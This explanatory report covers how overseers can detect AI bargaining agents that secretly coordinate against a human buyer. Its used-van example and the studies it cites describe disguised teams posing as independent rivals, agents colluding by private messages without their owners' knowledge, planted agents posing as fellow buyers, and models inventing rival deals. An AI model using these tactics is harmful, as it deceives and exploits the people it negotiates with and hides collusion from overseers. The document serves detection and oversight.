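# Detecting coordinated bargaining tactics among AI agents that negotiate with people

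## What counts as coordination between bargaining agents

A bargaining agent is an AI system that makes and answers offers on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. A person who negotiates with several agents at once usually cannot see whether they are working independently or together. This matters most when the person is collecting offers to compare. Three rivals put pressure on one another to improve their offers, but that pressure is missing if a single party is behind all three, even though the person sees the same three numbers.

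Agents of this kind already work in the car trade. The Drive's *BMW dealer forced to pay 5000 extra for used X3* recounts a Toronto case in which Zach Giacomelli agreed by text message to sell a used car back to a BMW dealership for 27,162.79 Canadian dollars, without knowing that his correspondent, "Quinn", was a chatbot. For buyers, the American company CarEdge launched an agent in July 2025 that contacts several dealers from a throwaway e-mail address and phone number. CarEdge reports more than 137,000 negotiation sessions, a figure that Canadian Auto Dealer's *The buyer brings backup* (2026) describes as unaudited. Researchers have also built HUMAINE, a setting in which one person negotiates with several AI agents at once. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) lists it among the benchmarks for bargaining between people and machines.

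### A van, three sellers and the terms of bargaining

Suppose a person wants a used van and three sellers' agents, A, B and C, offer similar ones. Each van cost its seller 9,000 dollars, and no seller will go below cost, so 9,000 dollars is each seller's reservation price, the worst price a party would still accept. Buyers' limits for such a van are around 12,000 dollars, and this buyer's limit is exactly 12,000. Both sides gain from a deal at any price between the two limits. This bargaining range is 3,000 dollars wide, and the parties haggle over how to split it. At 9,500 dollars, the buyer gains 2,500 dollars and the seller 500, while at 11,700 dollars, the buyer gains 300 and the seller 2,700.

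The most a buyer will pay one seller also depends on what other sellers offer. Someone who can have C's van for 10,000 dollars has no reason to pay B more than that for a similar one, even if the van is worth 12,000 to them. C's offer therefore limits what B can charge, but only while different principals control B and C. A principal who controls both agents can keep C's offer unattractive, so that the buyer is willing to pay B more.

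An anchor is an early number that pulls later judgements and offers towards itself. If A opens at $14,000, B's price of $11,700 may look cheap, even though B's van cost $9,000. Negotiators can create this effect deliberately, as in the good-cop/bad-cop tactic, where one makes harsh demands so that people more readily accept a partner's milder offer.

Say that the three agents leave this record:

| Agent | Opening demand (dollars) | Final offer (dollars) |
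|---|---|---|
| A | 14,000 | 13,800 |
| B | 12,400 | 11,700 |
| C | 12,500 | 11,900 |

The buyer takes B's van at 11,700 dollars. An overseer (a regulator, a marketplace operator or a firm's own auditor) then checks the record of the agents' conduct. The overseer finds it odd that A hardly moved from a price no buyer would pay, and that C stopped at 11,900 dollars when it could have won the sale at 11,500 and still made 2,500 dollars for its principal.

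### Five situations behind the same offers

The simplest explanation is an open team. One dealer owns all three vans, runs an agent for each and tells the buyer so. The dealer has instructed A to hold out and B to settle. This is explicit coordination, which means that the agents act jointly after exchanging messages or following a common instruction to do so. It may be lawful. A firm may decide the prices of its own stock, and the US Supreme Court held in 1984 that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under the main American antitrust statute. The buyer knows that C's price is not an independent check on B's and can look for another dealer. The overseer then only has to make sure that the disclosure is clear and that the agents do not mislead the buyer in other ways.

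The same dealer could also run the same three agents under three business names. The instructions and offers would not change, but the buyer would believe that three rivals had competed for the sale. Companies without AI have done much the same. Between 2013 and 2016, companies in the Ovimpex group submitted jointly prepared bids, which they presented as independent, for contracts from France AgriMer, a public body that was buying food for charities. The French competition authority opened a case and then dropped it, even though the companies had signed a settlement proposal (Autorité de la concurrence, *Responses to calls for tenders by subsidiaries of the same group*, 2020). The European Union's Court of Justice had ruled in 2018 that the ban on cartels does not apply when companies that form a single economic unit coordinate their bids.

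So a disguised team may not be a cartel, and an overseer who tries to prove a conspiracy between firms may lose a case that was really about deception. A public purchaser may ask bidders to disclose their links, according to the Autorité. EU law's principle of equal treatment can also bar an award to members of one economic unit whose separate bids are not independent, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *When EU public procurement and antitrust rules meet*. A private van buyer has to rely on consumer law. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) holds a business responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, and warns against misleading customers through what an agent says or omits. The guidance does not discuss one seller posing as three, but that seems unlikely to comply.

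Separate owners can reach the same result by agreement. For example, three independent dealers might agree not to sell below 11,700 dollars this month and instruct their agents accordingly. This too is explicit coordination, and the cartel rules apply in full. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) describes price fixing as an agreement among competitors, which may be written, verbal or inferred from conduct. Software can be used to carry out such an agreement. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) describes a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's marketplace and used pricing software to put the agreement into effect. Language-model agents could also exchange messages and settle on a joint plan without the dealers' knowledge. The overseer would then find evidence in the agents' logs but none in the dealers' correspondence.

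In tacit coordination, agents sustain a jointly profitable pattern by reacting to one another, without any agreement. The FTC's *1999 mini roundtable on oligopoly* (1999) gives the usual reasoning: where sellers are few, each expects the others to match a price cut, so a cut gains little and sellers avoid making one. The van example shows this if A is left out, one buyer arrives each week, and B and C, both asking 11,700 dollars, each make the sale half the time. Each then earns 1,350 dollars a week on average. If B cuts to 11,000, it is certain to make this week's sale and earns 2,000, a gain of 650. From next week C matches the cut, the two share the buyers again, and each earns 1,000 a week. That is 350 less than before, so two such weeks wipe out B's gain. An agent will therefore cut its price if it considers only today's sale, but not if it gives weight to later weeks.

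Experiments with language models show this difference. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) found that patient pricing agents in repeated markets arrived at supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above those that independent competition would produce, while short-sighted agents priced competitively. The mechanism requires the same agents to meet repeatedly over many buyers, because in a single sale C has no later week in which to respond to B's price cut.

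The proper response to tacit coordination is the least settled. American courts do not treat it as unlawful in itself. The CMA can sometimes address its effects through a market investigation, without having to show that the businesses reached an understanding. The operator of a van marketplace has more freedom than either because it can change what the agents see of one another's offers.

The remaining explanation is a common cause, something the agents share that makes them act alike without coordinating, such as a model, a prompt, an owner or market news. The FTC points out that wheat farmers' prices rise together after a drought without any agreement among the farmers. In the van case, wholesale prices may have jumped that morning. Or the dealers behind B and C may have bought agents that run on the same base model (the underlying language model), which gave them almost the same opening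 number. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) argues that agents with a shared base model can move together without exchanging a message. A's dealer, meanwhile, may overestimate the van's value. None of this is conduct that a penalty would correct. If the shared model does raise prices, the remedy is to choose a different model.

A common cause can be hard to distinguish from an agreement when dealers share a supplier. Two dealers who use the same pricing tool share a common cause. If the tool also uses each dealer's confidential figures in its recommendations to the other, the CMA treats it as a possible hub for collusion, and UK law can forbid the exchange even if the dealers never speak to each other.

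### Why offers alone rarely settle the question

Independent sellers watch one another and respond. If C drops its price an hour after B does, C could be a partner following a script or a rival trying not to lose the sale. The FTC tells businesses that they may monitor competitors' advertisements and match their discounts, provided that they decide to do so without an agreement. Most of the patterns that a coordinated group would leave in a record of offers could therefore also come from sellers acting independently.

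One well-known definition of collusion depends on punishment. The economist Joseph Harrington, quoted in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), takes firms to be colluding when their strategies reward a firm for keeping to a supracompetitive price and punish it for leaving that price. C's matching cut in the weekly example fits that definition, but over a single week it also looks like ordinary competition. Researchers also look for restraint. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) observes that punishment need not be costly to work, so an investigator may also have to consider whether sellers hold back from price cuts that would obviously be profitable in the short run. C's refusal to go below $11,900 is restraint of this sort, unless C's agent misjudged the buyer or negotiates poorly.

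A high price doesn't prove coordination either. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) describes a market with two sellers whose costs are 0.10 and 0.20, and buyers whose valuations of each product are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The sellers charge about 0.50 and 0.55 when they compete, and about 0.60 and 0.66 when they collude. Competitive prices are already far above cost because buyers see the products as different, and collusion adds only about 0.1. Similarly, if the van buyers care about colour, mileage or distance, independent dealers may well end up some way above 9,000 dollars, and an overseer who takes cost as the competitive price will see coordination where there is none. In practice, the overseer may not know the cost either.

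*Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* models a two-firm market with no channel for explicit or tacit collusion, and the firms' pricing algorithms still produce collusive prices. Observing how algorithms react to a forced price cut does not fully settle whether they are colluding. Calvano and colleagues made one pricing algorithm undercut its rival for a single period. The rival's price fell and then both prices recovered, which many readers interpreted as punishment followed by forgiveness. Later work, which *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) discusses, showed that strategies with no scheme of punishment and forgiveness can produce the same price pattern.

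Courts faced this difficulty long before pricing agents existed. Hartline and colleagues cite it as one reason American judges decline to impose liability for tacit collusion alone, and quote Judge Breyer, who asked how one could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". The matter is still open for language-model agents, and *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* lists methods for telling collusion from legitimate cooperation among its main research priorities.

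### Screens and false positives

The record of offers is still useful. It is often the only evidence an overseer has at the start, and it can help them decide where to look. A screen is a statistical check that flags suspicious patterns for closer study but does not by itself prove coordination. In the van market, a screen might flag any two agents whose final offers stay within 200 dollars of each other across many buyers. The CMA screens markets for algorithmic collusion and uses the results as one part of its evidence, not as a substitute for legal and economic analysis.

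The value of a mark from a screen depends on the screen's false-positive rate, which is the share of independent agents, or pairs of agents, that it wrongly marks as coordinating. Even a rate that sounds low can produce mostly false marks. A marketplace with 40 agents contains 780 possible pairs. Suppose that three of the agents secretly coordinate, which accounts for three pairs, and that the other 777 pairs are independent. With a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the screen will wrongly mark about 39 pairs on average. Even if it also catches all three coordinating pairs, more than nine in ten of the marked pairs will be independent.

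The rate has to come from somewhere, too. To estimate it, the overseer must run the screen on agents known to be independent, in a negotiation like the one under suspicion. Agents that post prices in a simulated shop are a doubtful substitute for agents that haggle over a van, and most of the existing methods come from the study of cartels and of software that posts prices. Applied to bargaining agents, the work falls into this order:

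1. Name the suspected tactic and the traces it would leave in the offers.
2. Learn how independent agents behave in the same kind of negotiation, and how often they coordinate without instructions.
3. Screen the record of offers.
4. Check whether a shared model, a shared owner or market news explains the pattern.
5. Test the agents directly, by measuring what better offers would have earned them and by changing their circumstances.
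6. Read the agents' messages and, with access to the model, its internal activations.
7. Weigh the evidence and choose the response that fits the situation.

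## How coordinated tactics work on a person, and the traces they leave

The good-cop/bad-cop tactic takes its name from police interrogation, where one officer threatens a suspect and a colleague offers sympathy. Sales teams use it too. *The Good Cop, Bad Cop Negotiation Strategy*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes two managers, Tim and Mindy. Mindy makes an insulting offer, and Tim nudges her to soften it. The other party soon treats Tim as an ally and makes unplanned concessions.

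In the van case, agent A would play Mindy's part and agent B Tim's. If one dealer secretly runs both agents, the tactic works on the buyer through an extreme anchor, a contrast, relief, and the fear of ending up with the harsh seller.

### How the harsh offer helps the mild one

A opens at 14,000 dollars. A negotiator who works alone has to be careful with an anchor like this, because a demand that drives the other side away earns nothing. The usual textbook advice, according to *Winning a battle but losing the war*, is to make the first offer as extreme as possible within a reasonable range. A can go outside that range because the buyer wants only one van, so the dealer loses nothing if the buyer leaves A for B.

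A's demand then makes B's price look lower by comparison. The three opening demands of 14,000, 12,400 and 12,500 dollars average 12,967 dollars, and B's final price of 11,700 dollars is 1,267 dollars below that. Without A, the average opening demand is 12,450 dollars, and B's price is only 750 dollars below it. Few buyers calculate an average, but many will have a rough sense of what sellers are asking, and A's demand raises that figure in their minds.

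Next, the buyer feels relief at dealing with a more agreeable seller. People tend to like those who agree with them and seem similar to them, and according to the Harvard page, a demanding partner heightens this effect. Stanford professor Robert Sutton, quoted on the same page, writes that the contrast makes the good cop's rewards seem sweeter and the bad cop's threats harsher. B might agree with the buyer that 14,000 dollars is absurd and take 300 dollars off its own price. A buyer who is glad to have found a sensible seller may stop pushing, or may tell B how much they can afford.

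The last step relies on fear, because anyone who turns down the good cop has to face the bad cop again. This threat is strong in a police station and weaker in a van market, where the buyer can leave and look for a fourth seller. Its strength in the market depends on how much time the buyer has and how many other vans are for sale.

A disguised team has an advantage over Tim and Mindy, whose target knows that they work for the same company. The van buyer believes that A is a separate dealer, so they treat A's price as evidence about the market. This is reasonable for someone who thinks that three unconnected dealers have priced similar vans. The buyer would therefore raise their estimate of a fair price even if anchors had no psychological effect on them. Telling the buyer who owns A would remove the false evidence, but A's price might still work as an anchor.

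Some forms of the tactic need only one negotiator. Sutton and Anat Rafaeli of the Technion described four variations in 1991, which the Harvard Program on Negotiation lists. In two of them, a pair of negotiators take turns with the target or argue with each other about how good a deal to offer. In the other two, a single negotiator switches between friendliness and impatience, or warns that the boss will offer worse terms tomorrow. One AI agent could use either of the single-negotiator variations on a buyer. That may be manipulative, but it is not coordination between agents, and comparing different agents' offers will not reveal it.

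### Experiments with human negotiators

According to the Harvard page, *Working Together but in Opposition* (Brodt and Tuchinsky, 2000) found that the good cop/bad cop tactic can be very effective at claiming value from its target, but only if the bad cop goes first.

If B speaks first and asks for $12,400, the buyer already has a moderate figure in mind when A demands $14,000. A's van then looks overpriced, and B gains little from A's demand. The order of the first messages is therefore one of the most useful facts in the record for an overseer.

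*The Good-Cop and Bad-Cop Negotiation Approach* (2020) reports a laboratory experiment at Ohio State University in which two teams negotiated a deal whose total value they could increase as well as divide. When one team used good-cop/bad-cop roles, the two sides together created more value, and that team took the larger share of it.

Some of this could come simply from negotiating in teams. Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996), in *Team negotiation*, found that joint profit rose when at least one side was a team, because teams exchanged more information and found more trades that suited both sides. But the teams did no better than the individuals they faced, although both had expected them to. Private meetings among team members did not give them an advantage either. The two experiments suggest that having several people on one side can increase joint profit, while dividing them into harsh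 and mild roles wins that side a larger share, but this reading is tentative because the designs differ. In the van case, the parties cannot increase joint profit as long as they discuss only price, and each extra dollar for B comes from the buyer.

In *Team negotiation*, human teams gained nothing from being able to confer in private. If the same holds for AI agents, an overseer who discovers that B and C can exchange private messages cannot conclude from this alone that the buyer paid more as a result.

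Even in the right order, the tactic can fail if the target recognises it. The negotiation scholar G. Richard Shell, cited by the Harvard Program on Negotiation, recommends confronting it directly, for example by telling Tim and Mindy which parts they seem to be playing. The tactic can also fail if the target has a good alternative. If an independent fourth dealer offers a similar van for 10,000 dollars, the buyer learns little from A's demand and has no reason to fear having to deal with A. A harsh agent may also be so unpleasant that the buyer gives up on the whole market, and the team loses the sale.

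Over time, the tactic can destroy trust and damage a negotiator's reputation. This risk restrains people who will meet again, but it probably restrains a disguised team of agents much less, because the dealer can drop A's business name and start again under a new one.

### What several AI agents do to one person's opinions

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which a person bargains over a price with a team of language-model agents playing harsh and mild roles. The closest research is on opinions, and it mostly tests staged consensus, in which several agents back the same view to win a person over.

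Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents, and analysed the answers of 93 participants. The agents supported the participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other. Every group received the same scripted arguments, with short replies added by GPT-4, so the groups differed mainly in the number of agents. When the agents opposed the participant's view, opinions on a six-point scale moved 0.51 points towards the agents' position in the three-agent group and 0.16 points away from it in the one-agent group.

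Five agents did not shift people significantly more than one did, although six participants in the five-agent group said, when asked, that they had felt pressure to agree, compared with four in the three-agent group and one in the single-agent group. One person likened the five agents to a high-school clique. Song and colleagues suggest that people resisted because unanimous opposition from five agents felt like a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds, a response psychologists call reactance. The experiment did not test that explanation, and the five-agent group was about seven years younger on average than the other two, which makes the groups harder to compare.

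Participants did not treat agreement among the agents as better evidence. They rated the influence of the agents' information about the same in all three groups. Song and colleagues think that people see AI agents as products of one underlying system, so a second agent with the same view only repeats the first. The participants knew how many AI agents they were talking to. A van buyer who believes A, B and C are separate dealers has a better reason to count their prices as three pieces of evidence, so a disguised team might have more influence than these agents did. But buyers know that sellers want a high price, and may resist them more than they would resist an agent with a view about video games.

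Agents can also disagree with one another, as a good cop and a bad cop do. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, compared united and divided groups. They had 127 people in Britain and the United States each discuss one question of values and one of fact, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family, with three agents that ran on GPT-4o. Each person met one of three arrangements:

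- **Majority:** all three agents opposed the participant throughout.
- **Minority:** one agent opposed the participant and two supported them.
- **Gradual convergence:** the discussion began with one opponent, and the two supporters changed sides in the third and fourth rounds.

Participants marked their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 at the start and after each of the four rounds. The arrangement made little difference on questions of value, but on questions of fact, people who faced a united majority moved furthest from their starting opinion, 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations more than people in the gradual-convergence group.

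But the participants did not all move in the same direction. Among those who faced the majority on a factual question, 24 per cent moved consistently towards the agents and 17 per cent consistently hardened their original view, while the rest went back and forth. The average shift towards the agents did not differ reliably between the three arrangements. A seller wants buyers to move in one particular direction, so these results support staged consensus less strongly than the size of the shifts suggests. The comparison is also somewhat noisy, since the minority and gradual-convergence groups had the same arrangement for the first two rounds, yet only the gradual-convergence group differed reliably from the majority group in those rounds.

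Lee and Lee found that participants' ratings of trust, usefulness and integrity were around 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations higher in the minority arrangement, where the agents were divided, than in the majority one. This must be partly because two of the three agents took the participant's side, but the disagreement itself may also have helped. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), their shorter paper on the same experiment, reports that some participants dismissed the supportive agents as "yes-men" and regarded the dissenter as more independent. If buyers react in the same way, a team with harsh and mild roles will arouse less suspicion than a team whose members all quote the same price.

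A team can also plant an agent that appears to be on the person's side. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) assigned participants to four groups of 120, and in each group an agent argued for healthier eating. In three of the groups, a second agent, Yuu, joined the participant as another target of persuasion. Yuu was sceptical at first. It accepted the argument in the third of five turns in two groups, and remained unconvinced to the end in the other. Some participants had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

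Among participants who had chatted with Yuu, those who then saw it give in changed their attitude by 0.63 points more, on a five-point scale, than those who saw it hold out. This comparison overstates the tactic's effect, because the persuader was 0.36 points less effective when Yuu held out than when there was no Yuu. Compared with having no Yuu, a friendly Yuu that gave in added only about 0.27 points, which was not statistically significant. Without the chat, a Yuu that gave in led to slightly less attitude change than no Yuu, though that difference could also be due to chance.

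The timing was clearer. Participants' own acceptance jumped between the second and third turns, just when Yuu gave in, but did not jump when Yuu held out. In the van market, the equivalent would be an agent that poses as another buyer, complains about prices alongside the real one and then declares that 11,700 dollars is fair after all.

It is an open question whether any of this carries over to prices, but an experiment could settle it. HUMAINE, the research setting in which one person negotiates with several agents, might be suitable. Researchers could randomly assign buyers either to a team of agents with harsh and mild roles or to three agents that have no information about one another, keep the sellers' costs the same in both groups, and compare the prices that buyers pay.

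### What people notice

Some participants in Lee and Lee's experiment suspected that the agents were working together. One wrote that the agents' unanimity "looked coordinated or scripted" and wondered why none of them raised a counterpoint. According to Lee and Lee, participants often inferred coordinated pressure when the agents sounded repetitive or did not respond to what participants had written, and many then held more firmly to their original view. When the agents converged gradually, some participants became more confident as the agents changed sides, and one felt they "must have missed something". Others suspected coordination when an agent switched without giving a reason, and began to resist again.

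The suspicious participants were right, since all three agents ran on the same model and the researchers' instructions determined which side each one took. But no group met agents that had formed their views independently, so we don't know whether people would have been just as suspicious of three honest agents that happened to agree. The same problem arises with human negotiators. The Harvard Program on Negotiation warns that an apparent good cop and bad cop may just have different personalities and concerns, and may take offence at being accused of using a tactic.

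A buyer may also be influenced without noticing it. The three arrangements in Lee and Lee's experiment had different effects on what participants did, but participants' reports of giving in to pressure or changing their minds did not differ reliably between them. A buyer who says that A's demand had no influence on them may therefore be mistaken. An overseer can treat a buyer's complaint as a reason to examine the record, but should not drop a case because the buyer noticed nothing.

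### What to look for in the record

Each tactic should leave its own pattern in a log of offers. The table lists the expected patterns for harsh and mild roles, staged consensus, common price floors and false rival offers. With a common price floor, the agents agree not to sell below a certain price. With a false rival offer, a partner poses as a competing buyer to push up the real buyer's bid. The entries are inferences from how the tactics work, and nobody has yet tested them on the records of bargaining agents.

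| Tactic | Order | Timing | Size of offers | Who closes the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh and mild roles | The harsh agent opens before the mild one | The mild agent improves its offer soon after the harsh one refuses to move | One demand far above what buyers pay, with tiny concessions; one moderate demand, with larger concessions | Nearly always the mild agent |
| Staged consensus | Agents state the same view in turn, or change sides one by one | Agreement builds shortly before the person must decide | Figures cluster around one number, often with similar reasons | Any of the agents |
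| Common price floor | No particular order | Concessions stop at the floor, however long the buyer haggles | Final offers bunch at or just above one figure, even if costs differ | Different agents, by chance or by turns |
| False rival offer | The rival appears after the buyer hesitates or bids low | The rival withdraws once the buyer bids more | Slightly above the buyer's latest bid | Never the rival |

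The van record fits more than one row. A came down by only 200 dollars from a price that no buyer would pay, while B came down by 700 and made the sale, which fits harsh and mild roles. B and C also stopped within 200 dollars of each other, well above their cost, which would fit a floor of 11,700 dollars. But the overseer has only the opening demands and the final offers. Before drawing strong conclusions from A's behaviour, they need the time of each message to see whether A spoke to the buyer before B did.

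What an agent responds to is a better clue to coordination than how quickly it responds. Human partners may have to leave the room to confer, but two agents can exchange a message in a fraction of a second. Suppose the buyer tells only A that they could pay up to $11,700, and B then lowers its price from $12,100 to exactly $11,700. If the marketplace keeps the conversations separate, B should not have known that figure. A single match may be luck, but repeated matches would suggest that information is passing between the agents. Matches are not a useful clue if the marketplace shows sellers one another's conversations, or if buyers tell every seller the same thing.

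False rival offers are hard to spot in a single sale. Suppose the buyer bids 11,000 dollars for B's van, agent D bids 11,300 on behalf of another supposed buyer, and D drops out when the real buyer goes to 11,600. A genuine buyer with a limit of 11,500 would do the same. The difference becomes visible over many sales, because a genuine buyer eventually buys a van or stops looking, while a false one keeps bidding and never buys.

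Good-cop/bad-cop tactics are particularly hard to detect with existing methods because the harsh and mild roles make agents differ in a patterned way. Screens developed for cartels mostly test for sameness, such as prices that stay unusually close together or hardly vary. The screen for final offers within 200 dollars of each other would flag B and C but miss A, which supplied the anchor and whose final offer was 1,900 dollars above C's. If C were not in the market, the screen would flag no one.

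One such pattern appears when partners swap roles. Suppose agents A and B each take a harsh line with half of their buyers. If they choose independently, exactly one of them will be harsh with about half of the buyers they share. If they work as a team and always assign one harsh and one mild role, this will happen with every buyer they share. With 12 shared buyers, independent agents would produce that result by chance once in 4,096 times.

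A common cause, such as a shared model or a jump in wholesale prices, would not easily explain such a record, because it tends to make agents behave alike. Competition might explain it, since an agent that can see a rival's harsh demand may make a mild offer just to win the sale. This check would also miss a team that never swaps roles. If A is always harsh and B is always mild, their record looks like that of two unconnected dealers, one of whom asks too much. To tell these cases apart, the overseer has to find out whether A is still harsh when B is not there to make the sale.

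## How language models negotiate on their own

Agent A's refusal to move from 14,000 dollars is suspicious only if A usually makes concessions. Some agents open high and hold out regardless of who else is selling, while others concede after two messages. An overseer therefore needs a baseline record of how each agent bargains when it has no partner to coordinate with. The record should cover the agent's opening offers, the size and speed of its concessions, how often it accepts an offer, and how strongly other parties' numbers influence its own.

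Experiments offer some guidance on all of these, but their results go out of date quickly. Many tested models from 2024, and those results can help an overseer decide what to measure but not predict how an agent on sale now will behave.

### Similar gains by different routes

Final prices alone would make a poor baseline. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player privately valued the other colours at between 10 cents and a dollar, so two players could both gain by swapping. The researchers then ran the same games with groups of language models, using May 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also ran the games with Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game that estimate the other players'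 valuations and revise the estimates after each acceptance or refusal.

In the game with three colours, people achieved 59 per cent of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62 per cent, though they traded differently. People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and other models usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and were often refused, yet they gained the most, 74 to 80 per cent of the maximum across the three versions of the game.

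Independent models that make generous offers and readily accept each other's can look as if they are coordinating. When two agents settle with almost no haggling, an overseer should first check whether each settles that easily with everyone. Qian and colleagues didn't put people and models in the same group, so it's unclear whether GPT-4o would have been as generous to a person.

### Opening offers and the pull of anchors

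Some agents hardly vary their opening offers. In an experiment in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), GPT-5.4 had to divide 100 points with a person and opened by offering 40 points in 128 of 130 games. Two unconnected sellers using that agent would have opened with the same offer about 97 per cent of the time. Matching offers can therefore suggest coordination only if each agent's offers normally vary.

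Other agents' offers depend heavily on the first number they see. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) reports that the opening price affected the final price when GPT-4 negotiated, and that buyers and sellers both tended to split the difference. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), which tested GPT and Gemini models, reports that a higher opening price from the seller generally led to a higher final price. The average price was lowest when the buyer made the first offer.

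Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, measured the effect of a high opening price in simulated sales of 161 items from Craigslist, a classified-advertising site. They scored each sale so that the seller got 0 at its lowest acceptable price and 1 at its target price. GPT-4o sellers with no special instructions averaged 0.61 against GPT-4o buyers. When the prompt told them to open above their target, the average rose to 0.98. Warning the buyer about this plan lowered it only to 0.92. The average for Llama 3 sellers rose from 0.15 to 0.78 with the high opening, then fell to 0.59 with the warning. Buyers running on o1 and QwQ, models that reason at length before answering, were less susceptible to the high opening.

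An anchor might also influence a rival seller. If the buyer tells B that A wants 14,000 dollars, B may hold out for more, even though the two dealers have never communicated. None of these experiments included a second seller, so an overseer would have to test for this.

### How agents concede and close

Concessions have a shape as well as a size. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared human negotiators with four small OpenAI models in the sale of a house. The seller would take no less than 225,000 dollars and the buyer would pay no more than 235,000. Each model played both sides of 100 negotiations, and the researchers fitted a curve to each side's offers:

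y = d + b tanh(ax − c)

Here x is the turn and y is the offer. The curve is flat at first, then steep, then flat again. The value d is its midpoint, b is half the distance the negotiator moves in total, a sets how fast the offers change, and c sets when. The steep part lasts about 1.32/|a| turns. In a negotiation of T turns, the share of the time that falls outside it is the negotiator's rigidity:

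rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

In a six-turn negotiation where the steep part takes up 1.3 turns, rigidity is 0.78, which means the negotiator gave way in one short burst and otherwise held firm. If the steep part takes up 5.3 turns, rigidity is 0.12, and the negotiator conceded steadily almost throughout.

Human buyers scored 0.64 and human sellers 0.72. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.01 as a buyer but 0.58 as a seller, so an overseer who had tested it only as a buyer would have misjudged its behavior as a seller. People typically settled on $230,000, the midpoint of the range. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled on $225,000, where the seller gains nothing. Their prices bunched at that figure because the sellers conceded until they reached their own limits, but a shared price floor would be expected to produce the same pattern.

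The models also bluffed. When negotiating in words, o4-mini invented an alternative deal in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for people. So a seller's agent that mentions another interested buyer may be bluffing alone, without a partner posing as that buyer.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest results for newer models. In its test, TERMS-Bench, 13 models bargained over a price with simulated counterparts that followed fixed rules. The simulation drew each counterpart's reservation price, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) and hid them from the model. Every model met the same 1,800 counterparts, so differences in the results can be attributed to the models.

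A deal was possible in two thirds of the cases. Twelve of the models closed at least 95 per cent of those, so the deal rate hardly distinguishes them. Their average share of the bargaining range did differ, from 52 per cent for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 69 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. So did their speed. When they opened as sellers, Doubao finished in 2.1 rounds on average and GLM-5.1 in 5.0. Zhang and colleagues sorted the models into five styles:

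| Style | Models | Typical conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor and hold | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opens high and concedes in small steps |
| Balanced | GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Opens moderately and makes one substantial concession |
| Anchor and concede | Grok 4.20, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | Opens high and gives way quickly |
| Accepter | GPT-5.4 | Makes many small concessions and drifts towards the other side's number |
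| Refuser | GPT-4o-mini | Opens high and soon breaks off |

In one sale, Claude Opus 4.6 could accept no less than 49.6, and the buyer could pay no more than 82.6. Claude asked for 88, came down to 83 and sold at 79, which gave it 89 per cent of the range between the two limits. In another sale, GPT-4o-mini asked for 90 from a buyer who could pay at most 51.6, and broke off after a single counter-offer. A behaved similarly in the van market, but GPT-4o-mini had no partner to help.

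No model changed style between buying and selling, or between the six kinds of counterpart in the test. But 12 of the 13 models took a larger share of the range as sellers than as buyers. For Claude Opus 4.7, the difference was 14 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues call these styles stable fingerprints, which is too strong. One of their measures is how often a deal closed because the counterpart accepted the model's offer, rather than the model accepting the counterpart's. On average, this rate varied only 37 per cent as much within a model as between models. But GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model with a rate of 34 per cent, accounts for most of the variation between models. The other twelve all fall between 68 and 81 per cent, and their published rates vary about as much within a model as between models, though some of the variation within each model is chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B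 are classed as different styles, even though both took 64 per cent of the range in their deals and had closing rates of 76 and 74 per cent. An overseer can expect an agent's style to persist, but should not infer from it which model a seller uses.

### One model, many sets of instructions

The instructions dealers give their agents can matter as much as the model. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all used GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with every other agent. MIT Sloan, the business school where part of the team works, puts the total at more than 180,000 negotiations.

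The researchers had another model score each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and sympathy), and they also compared agents by dominance. Warm agents reached deals more often and left their counterparts more satisfied, but they claimed less for themselves in the deals they reached, while dominant agents claimed more.

Two unconnected dealers could therefore appear to be running a good cop/bad cop routine just because they gave their agents different instructions. One dealer's assertive agent would demand a lot, the other's friendly agent would close more sales, and the dealers might not know about each other.

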